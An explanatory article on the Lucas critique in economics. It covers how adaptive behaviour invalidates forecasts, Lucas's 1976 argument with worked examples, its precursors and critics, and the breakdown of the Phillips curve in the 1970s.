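# The Lucas critique and forecasts invalidated by adaptive behavior

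## What does it mean for behavior to invalidate a forecast?

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics about the limits of forecasting from past data. The American economist Robert Lucas gave it its best-known form in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists of the time would measure how two quantities had moved together under one government policy, then use the measurement to predict the effects of a different policy. Lucas objected that people had chosen their behavior in response to the old policy, so under a new one they would choose differently and the measured relationship would shift. The same reasoning applies to any forecast that depends on people who notice what is going on around them and adjust.

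A common illustration is the United States Bullion Depository at Fort Knox, Kentucky, which has stored government gold since 1937 and has never been robbed. According to the U.S. Mint's *Fort Knox Bullion Depository* page, it holds 147.3 million ounces, worth close to $600 billion at the 2025 market price of a little over $4,000 an ounce. An analyst who wants to know whether the guards are worth what they cost might collect the security budget and the number of robberies for every year on record. The budget varies while robberies stay at zero, so spending on guards has no relationship with robbery in these data. An analyst who took that at face value would recommend removing the guards.

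The mistake is easy to see because everyone can imagine how robbers would respond. Thieves stay away from Fort Knox because of the guards, the granite and a vault that no single person knows how to open. The record of zero robberies reflects what thieves decide when they face those defenses. If the guards left, thieves would reconsider. Almost ninety years of data can't show what they would then decide, and another ninety years under guard wouldn't either, because thieves would still never have faced an unguarded vault.

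The same record is an excellent starting point for estimating the chance of a robbery next year if the guards stay. It gives what forecasters call a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in past cases they consider comparable. The difficulty is judging which cases are comparable. A year without guards is not comparable with the guarded years on record, even though the building, the gold and the thieves are the same.

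### Forecasting and predicting the effect of a change

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, distinguish decisions that require a prediction from decisions that require knowing what an action causes. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing brings rain, which a weather forecast can't show. Their real example of the first kind is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance program. The operation is worth its pain and cost only if the patient lives long enough to benefit. About 4 percent of patients die between one and twelve months afterwards, and a doctor who could identify them in advance could spare them the surgery without knowing why they were at risk.

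A forecaster can often do well with patterns whose causes nobody understands, provided that everyone carries on as before. Lucas granted that the large economic models of his day had this kind of success in the short run, but denied that it was evidence of their worth for comparing policies. Comparing policies takes a conditional forecast, which predicts what happens if somebody takes a stated action or a stated event occurs. For example, a record of years without robberies can support the forecast "There will be no robbery next year", but it doesn't support the conditional forecast "There would be no robbery next year if we dismissed the guards."

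When the stated action is a policy, it matters whether it is a single decision or a policy regime, which is a lasting rule by which a government or other authority acts. Guarding the gold every night is a regime. If all the guards fell ill one night and no thief heard about it, the gold would probably still be there in the morning, but the analyst would have learned nothing about what happens when everyone knows the depository is unguarded. People respond to a regime to the extent that they know about it and believe it will last.

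Expectations are central to this problem. They are people's beliefs about the future, such as what prices will be next year or whether a tax will stay. Sargent, in *Rational Expectations*, points out that the price of a crop depends on how many acres farmers plant, which depends on the price they expect at harvest. A currency can lose value partly because people expect it to and rush to get rid of it. Economists often also assume rational expectations, which means that people's forecasts agree, on average, with what the true process produces. This assumption is milder than its name suggests, because people can be wrong often, and badly, as long as they don't keep erring on the same side. Sargent argues that someone who has to forecast the same price repeatedly, and loses money on mistakes, will tend to drop a rule that keeps failing. That argument doesn't cover a first-time event, like the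 week after Fort Knox lost its guards, and it is hard to say how quickly thieves would catch on.

### Patterns and what lies under them

"Guard budgets have no relationship with robberies" is an example of a reduced-form relationship, a statistical relationship between observed quantities that is estimated without modeling the decisions that produce it. A structural (or deep) parameter, by contrast, is a quantity, such as a preference or a technology, that the analyst assumes will not change when policy does. A standard gold bar weighs about 27.5 pounds with or without a guard, and thieves presumably like money just as much either way. An analyst could try to use such quantities to predict what thieves would do at an unguarded vault, even though nobody has ever observed one.

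Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, illustrates the difference with a car. A driver who runs speed tests on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relationship between throttle pressure and the car's top speed, and can use it to hold any speed on that road. But the relationship doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold when the engine is worn. Haavelmo calls such durable relationships "autonomous" because they describe one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the others.

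One cannot tell from the data alone which kind of relationship one has found. Haavelmo gives the example of banks that raise their interest rate whenever lending exceeds savings and lower it whenever lending falls short. In his model, excess lending pushes up prices. As long as the banks follow this rule, interest rates and prices rise together, and an observer with only the figures might conclude that higher interest rates raise prices. But banks that deliberately set a higher rate would lend less and hold prices down. The correlation is real, but it results from the banks' rule, so a government that tried to raise prices by raising interest rates would have the opposite effect.

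Haavelmo concludes that no formal method can identify which relationship is safe to use. The analyst has to know or assume something about how the banks and their customers behave. A relationship's long survival doesn't show that it is safe either. The throttle relationship may hold for years if the road stays flat and nobody touches the engine, and a fragile pattern in an economy can last for decades if the conditions behind it happen to last. Calling a parameter structural always involves assuming that it will stay the same, and "structural" is a matter of degree, since what is fundamental in one model may follow from something deeper in another.

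### Four ways in which behavior breaks a pattern

Suppose a state suspends its sales tax on household appliances for a single weekend, and sales of washing machines triple. If the governor forecasts that abolishing the tax would triple sales permanently, the forecast will be wrong, because most of the weekend's customers needed a machine anyway and hurried to buy it while the tax was off. If the tax were gone permanently, nobody would have to hurry. If the state instead held a tax-free weekend every November, shoppers would learn to wait for it, and appliance stores would sell less in October. The tax cut is the same size in each case, but people expect different things under each policy regime and so behave differently.

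A standard correction for temporary measures will not fix the governor's forecast, because the direction of the error depends on the tax. A brief sales-tax cut exaggerates the effect of a lasting one, but the error runs the other way for income tax. Sargent explains that a temporary income-tax cut barely changes people's lifetime wealth, so they spend little of it, and a forecaster who measured that response would underestimate how much a permanent cut would raise spending. A forecaster can predict the direction of the error only by thinking through the shopper's decision.

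People may also respond to the forecast itself. In July 2011 a bridge project closed ten miles of Interstate 405 in Los Angeles, one of the busiest freeways in the world, for a weekend. Officials warned of gridlock, the mayor spoke of "an absolute nightmare", and the press took up the name Carmageddon. Taylor and Wachs (2014), in *Carmageddon in Los Angeles*, compared traffic on that weekend with ordinary summer weekends. On the 405 to the north and south of the closure it fell by more than half, and there were measurable drops more than 50 miles away. Drivers had not switched to buses or moved their trips to another weekend. Most had simply canceled them. This was a self-defeating forecast, one that becomes false because people act on it. (A self-fulfilling forecast becomes true for the same reason, as when people flee a currency that they expect to fall.)

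It is harder to say whether the officials were wrong, because their underlying claim was that there would be terrible jams if everyone drove as usual, and that condition was never met. It is also hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the closure itself, since drivers whose routes ran through the closed stretch had reason to stay home anyway. A second weekend closure in 2012 provides some evidence. Officials and the press were calmer, drivers gave up far fewer trips, traffic on nearby streets rose, and by Sunday freeway traffic was back to normal even though the road was still partly closed. But by then drivers had also lived through the first closure and seen the empty roads, so either the milder warnings or that experience could account for the difference. Taylor and Wachs think both contributed.

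A pattern can also break when a limit that shaped behavior goes away. Britain continued to ration sweets after the Second World War. A forecast of demand based on sales in those years would have reflected the size of the ration, which was the binding constraint, meaning the limit that determined how much people bought. Rationing ended in April 1949. According to The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, demand then ran down supplies, some shops in Dundee had to ration customers themselves, and official rationing returned four months later. Children had wanted more sweets all along, but the ration had kept sales below that demand.

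The government's next attempt to end rationing, in February 1953, succeeded. The food minister announced it only the afternoon before, hoping to avoid the queues of 1949. A report from the day, reprinted by The Independent, quotes a manufacturer who was relieved that children had not had weeks of notice to save up their pocket money. Lifting the limit created the extra demand, but the size of the rush depended partly on what people knew beforehand.

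Finally, an opponent may change method or target. A cyclist might use the same steel lock outside the same station for ten years without losing a bicycle. If cheap battery-powered grinders that can cut through the lock in a minute or two then come on the market, those ten years are no longer much of a guide to the risk of theft. This is true even though the cyclist has done nothing differently and no authority has changed a rule. Similarly, if police start to watch the station because most thefts happen there, thieves may move to the library. Both are examples of adversarial adaptation, in which an attacker changes method or target in response to defenses or new tools. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest studying a version of the library case, in which people change their behavior as police or regulators change the algorithms they use to direct monitoring.

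Behavior is harder to forecast when the people involved are opponents, because they gain from the forecast's errors. A shopper who waits for the tax-free weekend does not care whether the governor's estimate is right, but a thief benefits from finding a place where the police estimate is wrong. The errors therefore concentrate where the defense is weakest.

The Lucas critique proper covers only cases where a government changes its rules and people revise their plans in response. Lucas's best-known example was the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and the rate of wage or price inflation. Behavior can also invalidate a forecast when policy stays the same, as when a warning empties a freeway or a new tool defeats a lock. In these cases too, the past pattern came from choices people made under conditions that have since changed. Traffic on a normal Saturday, for example, results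 from the decisions of many drivers who expect a normal Saturday.

Some cases fit two categories. Dismissing the guards at Fort Knox would be a change of regime, so the example belongs to the Lucas critique, although the people who would respond are opponents. Ending sweet rationing was also a government decision, but it fits better as a lifted limit, because customers already wanted the sweets and needed only permission to buy them, not a change in beliefs. A limit can also disappear without government action, as when a factory expands or a machine gets cheaper.

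## What did Lucas argue in 1976?

In the early 1970s, economists who advised governments relied on large statistical models of the national economy. A model had equations for household spending, business investment and wages, estimated from postwar data. To compare two policies, an economist would run each one through the same equations and see which gave the better result. Lucas argued that these comparisons were worthless because a change in policy would change the equations themselves. Even someone who knew the true equations under the old policy would mispredict the effects of the new one.

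### The equations

Lucas wrote the standard approach roughly like this:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t (output, prices and so on), x(t) represents the outside forces acting on it, including policy, and ε(t) represents random shocks. The economist chooses the form of F in advance and estimates θ (theta), a list of numbers such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. A policy is a path for x, such as a tax rate for each of the next ten years. The economist holds θ fixed and compares the results of different paths.

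Lucas argued that θ summarizes people's decisions, and that nobody can decide how much to save or invest without some view of future income, prices and taxes. The θ that an economist measures therefore depends on what people expected under the old policy. Holding θ fixed while changing the policy assumes that people will keep those expectations under the new one.

Lucas proposed two equations instead:

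x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

G is the rule that policy follows, λ (lambda) is the set of numbers that define the rule, and η(t) is random departures from it. If the rule were to cut taxes by 2 percent whenever unemployment passed 7 percent, λ would contain the 2 and the 7. A change of policy is now a change in λ. It alters both the path of taxes and θ, which describes how people respond to taxes. The standard method captures only the change in the path. To evaluate a policy properly, an economist has to estimate the function θ(λ), which describes how behavior depends on the rule.

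### A permanent raise

Household spending was the easiest case because economists had a theory of it with a good record. Milton Friedman had proposed that people spend a steady share, k, of their permanent income, the constant yearly income that would be worth as much to them as the uneven stream they expect. This is why people spend most of a lasting raise but little of a temporary income-tax cut.

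People have to estimate their permanent income. John Muth, another American economist, had worked out the conditions under which the best forecast is a weighted average of past incomes, with each year counting for less than the one after it by a constant factor, w. If those conditions hold, an economist who watches a household for many years will find that its spending, c, closely follows this equation, where y is now its income:

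c(t) = k(1 − β)y(t) + kβ(1 − w)[y(t) + w·y(t−1) + w²·y(t−2) + …]

The discount factor, β, is the value today of a dollar due next year. The equation fits well, and an economist could find it by trial and error without knowing any of the theory.

Suppose the government promises every household an extra $1,000 a year forever, and households believe it. Permanent income immediately rises by $1,000, and spending by k times $1,000. An economist who puts the extra money into the fitted equation predicts a slow rise, because the equation reflects how households treated past changes in income, which might or might not have lasted. The prediction for the nth year is only a fraction 1 − βwⁿ of the true effect. Lucas gave only the algebra, but with a discount factor of 0.95 and a weight of 0.7, the prediction is about a third of the true effect in the first year, 53 percent in the second and 84 percent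 in the fifth.

That error fades, but Lucas showed that a supplement that grows every year causes a lasting one. If it grows by 2 percent a year, then with the same discount factor and weight, the prediction levels off at about 59 percent of the true effect. Random supplements that average zero cause a different error. Households that know about them will treat any one year's income as a poorer guide to the future and react less to it. The fitted equation then predicts average spending correctly but always gets the amount of variation wrong.

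Lucas called such forecasts "correctibly incorrect", because the theory shows how to fix them. The share k and the discount factor β stay the same under the new policy, and only the forecasting rule changes. An economist who knows the new policy can calculate the new rule and therefore θ(λ), at least in this example.

### A temporary tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. In 1967 the American economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much such credits raise investment, and Lucas called their work an example of the state of the art "at its best". They implicitly assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments often use a credit to fight a recession, expecting firms to hurry to use it because they know it won't last.

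The size of the error depends on what it costs a firm to own a machine for a year. Suppose a machine costs $100 and depreciates by 15 percent a year, and the firm's investors require a yearly return of 14 percent (the cost of capital). At the end of the year the firm owes its investors $114 and has a machine worth $85, so the year costs $29. With a 10 percent credit, the machine costs $90 and the firm owes $102.60. If the credit is permanent, anyone can buy new machines at the same discount next year, so the firm's used machine is worth only $76.50. The year then costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

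If the credit will be gone next year, what remains of the machine will be worth the full $85, and using it for the year costs the firm $17.60. In effect, the firm buys at a discount before the price goes back up. In a year without a credit, a firm that expects one next year waits, because a machine bought today at full price will soon compete with discounted ones. Both effects widen the gap in investment between years with a credit and years without.

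| What firms expect | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Difference | Compared with permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, but permanent once offered | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | 4.5 times |
| On and off in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | about 7 times |

The dollar amounts assume a 10 percent credit and leave out the tax on profits, but neither affects the ratios, which Lucas reported. Lucas considered the middle row the more realistic case. The model assumes that firms make all their adjustments within a year, and Lucas thought the ratio of 4.5 would probably be somewhat smaller with realistic delays. Even so, the true stimulus could be several times the standard estimate. In this example, the critique implies that a short-lived credit is much stronger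 than economists had thought, so it should not be read as an argument that policy is weak.

Lucas could not say what effect the American investment tax credit of 1962 had, because it was new and nobody could tell what rule firms believed the government was following. Sweden offers a better test, because it ran a similar scheme for more than fifteen years and firms understood it. Firms could put part of their profits into an interest-free account at the central bank instead of paying tax on them, and the government released the money for investment during recessions. The American economist John Taylor studied the scheme, and the *Editors' Summary* in Brookings Papers on Economic Activity (1982) reports his results. A release cut the net price of a typical building project by 16 to 30 percent, depending on the discount rate. Swedish investment in buildings rose and fell with the economy much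 less than American investment did, until the scheme became a permanent stimulus in the 1970s and the swings grew. Taylor credited the scheme with only part of the difference, because Sweden's economy was already steadier and firms there had less reason to change their plans in a bad year.

### The syllogism

After a similar treatment of the Phillips curve, in which sellers mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods, Lucas reduced the paper to a single syllogism. With its unstated step filled in, it goes like this:

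1. The equations of an economic model consist of people's best decisions, given their circumstances.
2. People's best decisions change systematically when the pattern of something that matters to them changes, such as their income or the price of machines.
3. A change of policy changes such patterns. (Lucas left this step for the reader.)
4. Therefore any change of policy systematically changes the equations.

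The conclusion is only as strong as steps 1 and 3. Some equations in a model describe technology or accounting, and a policy change need not affect them. The word "any" is also too strong if taken literally, because a policy that nobody notices or cares about won't change anyone's decisions. The syllogism also doesn't show how much the equations will change. The tax credit example shows that the effect can be very large, but it is one calculation with particular numbers, which Lucas offered as an order of magnitude.

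### What Lucas did not claim

Lucas accepted that the large models forecast well in the short run, but noted that forecasters had kept them accurate by departing from their own theory. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and lowered an equation's predictions when they had recently been too high. Lucas pointed out that these practices make sense if θ drifts over time. Someone who keeps correcting for the drift can forecast next quarter well without knowing where θ will be in ten years, let alone under another policy.

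Many practical advisers hoped that a model's parameters, θ, would change slowly enough for the model to remain roughly right for a few quarters after a change of policy. Lucas called this hope "both false and misleading". For example, when households know that an income-tax surcharge is temporary, they barely cut their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend rises immediately.

The argument doesn't require people to know everything. Lucas expected them to adapt slowly in most cases and denied that they could instantly work out what a government was doing. The economist Franklin Fisher had objected that people can still be fooled some of the time. Lucas agreed, but replied that this doesn't make the standard method any more reliable. If a government deliberately misleads people, an economist who doesn't know what they believe can't predict what they will do. Lucas concluded that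 no model, existing or conceivable, could forecast the effects of arbitrary and unannounced policy decisions.

The paper therefore ends by favoring announced rules. If a government adopts a rule, discusses it openly and keeps to it, people and economists can form the same expectations about policy, and economists have some hope of calculating how people will respond. Lucas did not claim that rules produce better results than a capable official's judgment. The official might well do better, but nobody could establish this in advance from data, because nobody could predict how people would respond to decisions that follow no pattern.

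Many economists took this further than Lucas had. The economist Christopher Sims (2007) recalled in *Monetary Policy Models* that many, perhaps most, understood the critique to mean that the monthly business of setting monetary policy was trivial or irrelevant, and that economists should study only the choice of rules. That doesn't follow, because a central bank that keeps to its usual pattern still has to decide what to do this month, and for that it needs a forecast based on that pattern.

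### Who had said it before

Lucas admitted that a careful reader could find nearly all of the essay's content in earlier work. The oldest source he named was Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He credited Knight with the idea that an outsider can predict people's responses only if the outsider shares their understanding of the uncertainties they face. Muth gave the idea its modern form in 1961 with the assumption of rational expectations. A footnote also credits the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, even though Lucas was attacking Tinbergen's theory of economic policy.

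The argument that a well-fitting relationship can fail when something else changes goes back at least to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. In 1938 Frisch wrote a memorandum on the difference between statistical and theoretical relations for a conference on Tinbergen's work, and Haavelmo took from it the term "autonomy" and many of the ideas behind the car example. Haavelmo defined a relationship as more autonomous the larger the share it holds in of all the structures the economy might plausibly have. A relationship that combines two others can never be more autonomous than either of them.

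The spending equation that Lucas criticized is a combination of this kind. It merges how households spend their permanent income with how they forecast it, so it fails if either changes, even though the spending rule stays the same when policy changes. In a later discussion, printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo observed that the link between the past and a new economic regime may be the value of a parameter rather than the expected value of one quantity given another. In the example, k and β keep their values under the new regime, but the fitted equation no longer holds.

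In 1953 Jacob Marschak, a member of the Cowles Commission, argued that a policymaker can rely on a purely statistical relationship as long as the structure behind the data stays the same. The commission was an American research group that did much to build modern econometrics. In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz, an American economist who had also worked with the commission, added that whether an equation counts as structural depends on which changes are being considered.

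Economists then largely neglected the subject. Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, found that citations of Haavelmo's 1944 work in books with "econometrics" in the title fell to zero in the decade after 1953. Hoover notes that autonomy became a major concern again only with Lucas, who credited Marschak and ignored Haavelmo. Haavelmo had warned that a relationship might break down after a change in the economy. Lucas's 1976 paper mainly added a way to calculate, using rational expectations, what would replace it.

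### Is the argument consistent with itself?

In the tax credit example, firms know that the credit comes and goes, and they plan for it. But when Lucas compares one rule with another, people behave as though each rule will last forever. If governments can change the rule, people with rational expectations should have given that some probability all along, so data from the old rule already reflect their precautions against a new one. The economists Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon made this objection in 1982 to the method that Lucas and Sargent had developed from the critique, which estimates people's preferences under one rule and then simulates their behavior under others.

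Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, accepted the critique in principle but thought that governments rarely switch from one fixed rule to another. According to the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity summary, the public has good reason to doubt a government that announces such a switch. Policy comes out of bargaining among many politicians, none of whom can guarantee the result. A government may also enjoy the benefits of announcing a rule and then abandon it when the drawbacks appear. So people revise their beliefs gradually, and the relationships in the data should drift more than they jump. Sims regarded the critique as "a cautionary footnote" to the usual methods of policy analysis.

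Grossman (1984) recounts in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Sargent and the economist Neil Wallace had noticed the inconsistency as early as 1976, and that Sargent later admitted the method contained an "internal contradiction". Sargent kept using it because a fully consistent model would also have to predict which rule the government will choose, leaving the policymaker no freedom and an adviser nothing to advise on. He said that this would "subvert normative economics".

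Grossman showed that part of the trouble comes from confusing the effect of a cost that has always been higher with the effect of a cost that rises now. In Grossman's example, fewer students enroll in engineering when this year's cost rises, but more enroll when they expect a higher cost next year, because some start early to avoid it. Suppose that $1,000 more this year deters 5,000 students, and that $1,000 more expected next year leads 3,000 to enroll early. If the cost had always been $1,000 higher, 2,000 fewer students would enroll each year. But if the cost rises by $1,000 now, and such increases fade by half each year, students expect only $500 of it to remain next year. Only 1,500 enroll early, so enrollment falls by 3,500.

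The figure of 2,000 describes a different history, while 3,500 is a forecast. The two agree only when the change is permanent and people believe it is. The method that Lucas and Sargent recommended gives the first figure, so it works as a forecast to the extent that a new rule lasts. In Grossman's model, however, an economist who treats the old regime as fixed will estimate people's behavior well only if past regime changes faded quickly, whereas the forecast depends on the next one persisting.

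## Why did the Phillips curve trade-off break down in the 1970s?

Lucas's third example was the Phillips curve, which mattered more to governments than the equations for household spending or investment. In the 1960s, American data seemed to show that a country could get a little less unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. In the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas held that a lasting trade-off had never existed. His main opponents were the Keynesians, who thought governments could steady the economy by managing total spending and had built many of the models he attacked. They blamed oil and food prices instead.

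### A curve with warnings attached

The Phillips curve is named after the economist A. W. Phillips, who in 1958 compared wage growth with unemployment in the United Kingdom. He fitted a curve to data from 1861 to 1913, when wages rose faster at times of low unemployment, and found that data from later decades lay close to it. He then used the curve to estimate the unemployment rate at which prices would hold steady, and called his conclusions tentative. Vansteenberghe (2026) follows the idea from Phillips's 1958 paper to the present in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*.

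Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States in 1960. They replaced wage growth with price inflation by allowing for productivity growth, and called the result a "menu of choice" between unemployment and stable prices. They described the numbers as their best guesses, and Hoover later showed that they had run no regression. They also warned that government policy over the next few years might shift the curve.

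Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps explained in 1967 and 1968 why it would shift. Workers care about what their wages will buy. If they expect prices to rise by 3 percent, they want 3 percent more pay just to stay level, and firms that pay it raise their prices. Inflation therefore depends on what people expect as well as on unemployment:

inflation = expected inflation − a × (unemployment − natural rate)

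The number a measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment. The natural rate is the level of unemployment at which inflation matches what people expected. Friedman thought this rate could change because it depended on how the markets for labor and goods work.

Suppose that a is 0.5, the natural rate is 5 percent, and people expect this year's inflation to match last year's, which was zero. A government that holds unemployment at 4 percent gets inflation of 0.5 percent in the first year. People then expect 0.5 percent, so the second year brings 1 percent, the third 1.5 percent and the tenth 5 percent. If the government then lets unemployment return to 5 percent, inflation stays at 5 percent. Reducing inflation takes a period of unemployment above 5 percent. So there is a trade-off for a while but, in Friedman's words, "there is no permanent trade-off".

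### What happened to the numbers

Friedman and Phelps published before the worst of the inflation, so the next fifteen years tested their argument. These are annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that compiles the official figures:

| Year | Unemployment (%) | Consumer price inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
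| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1979 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 |
| 1983 | 9.6 | 3.2 |

Until 1969 unemployment fell and inflation rose, so the country seemed to be moving along a curve like Phillips's. By 1971 unemployment had risen most of the way back to its 1961 level, but inflation was more than four times as high as in 1961. In 1979 unemployment was about the same as in 1971, but inflation was above 11 percent.

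The short-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment survived the 1970s, but the Phillips curve kept shifting. QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation*, an online lecture based on Sargent's 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation*, fits a line to monthly data for 1960 to 1983 and finds that each extra percentage point of unemployment went with 0.43 points more inflation, the opposite of a trade-off. But when the lecture isolates swings lasting two to seven years, inflation and unemployment do tend to move in opposite directions, with inflation lagging by about six months.

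Lucas observed that the Phillips curves in the forecasting models of the time had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation but not the adverse shift that the inflation then caused.

### Sellers who can't see the whole economy

Friedman and Phelps had argued that expectations matter. Lucas wanted a model in which people form expectations rationally and a Phillips curve still appears in the data. He imagined many separate markets for the same good. A seller who sees the price rise can't tell at first whether local demand has risen or prices are rising everywhere. The seller should produce more in the first case but not in the second, because the extra money buys no more goods when all prices have risen.

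Let p be the general price level and z(i) the amount by which the price in market i differs from it. Both are in logarithms, so that a difference of 0.01 is about 1 percent. The seller sees only the sum:

p(i) = p + z(i)

Before seeing the price, everyone expects the general level to be m. The seller's best guess of the general level is a weighted average of that expectation and the price that has just appeared:

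best guess of p = (1 − h)·p(i) + h·m

h = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the local differences and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. When general prices are easy to predict, σ² is small and h is close to 1, so the seller reads nearly all of a surprise as local demand. Output in the market then exceeds its normal level by some multiple, b, of the gap between the local price and the best guess:

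extra output(i) = b·[p(i) − best guess of p] = b·h·[p(i) − m]

Across many markets the local differences cancel out, which leaves an equation for the whole economy:

output = normal output + b·h·(p − m)

In this model, only the difference between the actual and expected price levels affects output. Firms that produce more also hire more, so unexpected inflation coincides with low unemployment.

Suppose everyone knows that inflation averages 2 percent. Surprises in the general price level are typically 1 percentage point, and local differences are typically 2 points. Then h is 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8, and if b is 0.5, each point of surprise inflation adds 0.4 percent to output. Over many years, an economist sees output 0.4 percent above normal whenever inflation is 3 percent, and 0.4 percent below normal whenever it is 1 percent. The points lie along a stable line, and adding past inflation to the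 equation doesn't improve the fit.

An adviser who trusts the line would tell the government that 6 percent inflation keeps output 1.6 percent above normal every year. That is true only while people expect 2 percent inflation. Once they expect 6 percent, 6 percent inflation leaves output at its normal level, and raising output 0.4 percent above normal takes 7 percent inflation instead of 3. If the government then returns to 2 percent inflation while people still expect 6, output falls 1.6 percent below normal. The line looked stable because average inflation was steady, and the adviser's policy would raise that average.

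Erratic policy worsens the trade-off as well as shifting it. If general surprises grow from 1 point to 4, h falls to 0.2, because sellers learn that a higher price usually means higher prices everywhere. A point of surprise inflation then adds only 0.1 percent to output.

The model also explains why early statistical tests seemed to refute Friedman and Phelps. If workers insist on full compensation for expected inflation, each extra percentage point of expected inflation should add a full point to wage growth. In 1970 the American economist Robert Gordon tested this by measuring how wages responded to past inflation, and estimated that each extra point added only 0.45 points. Taken at face value, that meant a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting higher but stable inflation. Lucas reported that simulations with most of the large models also contradicted the Friedman-Phelps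 view.

Sargent had pointed out the flaw in such tests in 1971. Suppose inflation averages 2 percent, and half of any departure from the average usually disappears within a year. A worker who sees 4 percent will sensibly expect 3. Wages then rise by half a point for each extra point of past inflation, even though workers demand full compensation for the inflation they expect. If the government held inflation at 4 percent permanently, workers would learn to expect 4 and wages would catch up. The estimate of 0.45 reflects how long inflation used to last under the old policy, so it can't be used to predict what would happen under a policy of lasting inflation. In 1977, after revisions to the official data, Gordon reported an estimate of one.

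The weakest part of Lucas's explanation is its assumption that sellers mistake general inflation for rising local demand. Governments publish price indexes every month, so it is hard to see why this confusion would last a year or more. Many later economists assumed instead that firms change their prices only occasionally and so have to look ahead when they do. Expected inflation still shifts the curve in that account, so the case against a permanent trade-off doesn't depend on sellers being confused.

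### Oil and food

Keynesian economists generally did not dispute Lucas's logic, but they doubted that it explained stagflation, the combination of high inflation and high unemployment that followed the jump in oil prices in October 1973. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, collects their replies, which most histories of economics leave out. Expensive oil raises firms' costs, so prices go up. It also leaves households with less to spend on other things, so firms sell less and lay people off. A supply shock of this kind raises inflation and unemployment together without any change in how people form expectations.

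Lawrence Klein, who had led much of the work on large macroeconomic models, ran simulations on one of the best known, the Wharton model. A change in government spending or taxes produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a rise in food or fuel prices increased both. Otto Eckstein used another large model to test seven explanations for the high inflation and high unemployment of the time, including changes in monetary policy, a fall in the dollar, the end of price controls and the energy crisis. Only the energy crisis reproduced both.

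Other Keynesians checked whether the equations had changed. Alan Blinder reasoned that if people had started to forecast inflation differently, the link between past and present inflation should have changed. He found no significant break in that link between 1955 and 1987. Gordon and Stephen King found that the pattern of money supply growth changed in 1967 but the inflation equation did not. Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reported in 1995 that a Phillips curve that included oil prices had shown little or no instability for 35 years.

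These results are good evidence about 1974 and 1975, when inflation rose from about 6 to 11 percent and unemployment then climbed to 8.5 percent. They don't explain the earlier shift. Inflation rose from 1.6 to 5.5 percent between 1965 and 1969. In 1971, two years before the oil shock, it was still 4.4 percent, with unemployment near 6 percent.

The equations that stayed stable also differed from the 1960 curve. Blinder's and Fuhrer's use past inflation as a stand-in for expected inflation, and Fuhrer's gives it the full weight that Friedman and Phelps said it should have. Such an equation already implies that the trade-off shifts when inflation lasts. By this stage the two sides disagreed on the narrower question of whether people had changed their method of forecasting inflation when policy changed. On that question, the evidence from the 1970s better supported the Keynesians.

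In a 1982 letter to Stanley Fischer, another of his critics, Lucas separated the question of whether the standard models are unreliable for comparing policies from the question of whether that defect caused their bad forecasts in the 1970s. An economist can accept that the models are unreliable and still blame oil for most of the forecasting errors. Fischer took roughly this position. He thought Lucas's general point was correct, but complained that nobody had shown how it was connected to the errors.

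### What ended the inflation

The next test came when Paul Volcker, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in August 1979, sharply tightened monetary policy. If expectations were as flexible as some of Lucas's followers thought, an announced change of policy might lower inflation with little loss of output. Gordon and King estimated instead that lowering inflation by one percentage point would mean losing 4.3 percent of a year's output. Inflation fell, with a severe recession, and several Keynesian economists calculated that the output lost per point was about what estimates from the 1970s had implied.

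The economist Bennett McCallum objected that Lucas's argument applies only to policies people expect the government to carry through. Americans had seen earlier campaigns against inflation fade, so they may have waited to see whether this one would last. That is plausible, but without a measure of what people believed, the same explanation can account for any disinflation that raises unemployment.

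In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of unemployment from that of beliefs about national policy by comparing American states. They used government price records to build price indexes for individual states back to 1978. If unemployment rises in Texas but not in Illinois, restaurant prices should rise more slowly in Texas. A change in what Americans think about the Federal Reserve affects both states alike, so it does not affect the comparison. They focused on goods and services that people buy locally, because firms often set the prices of other goods nationally, regardless of local economic conditions.

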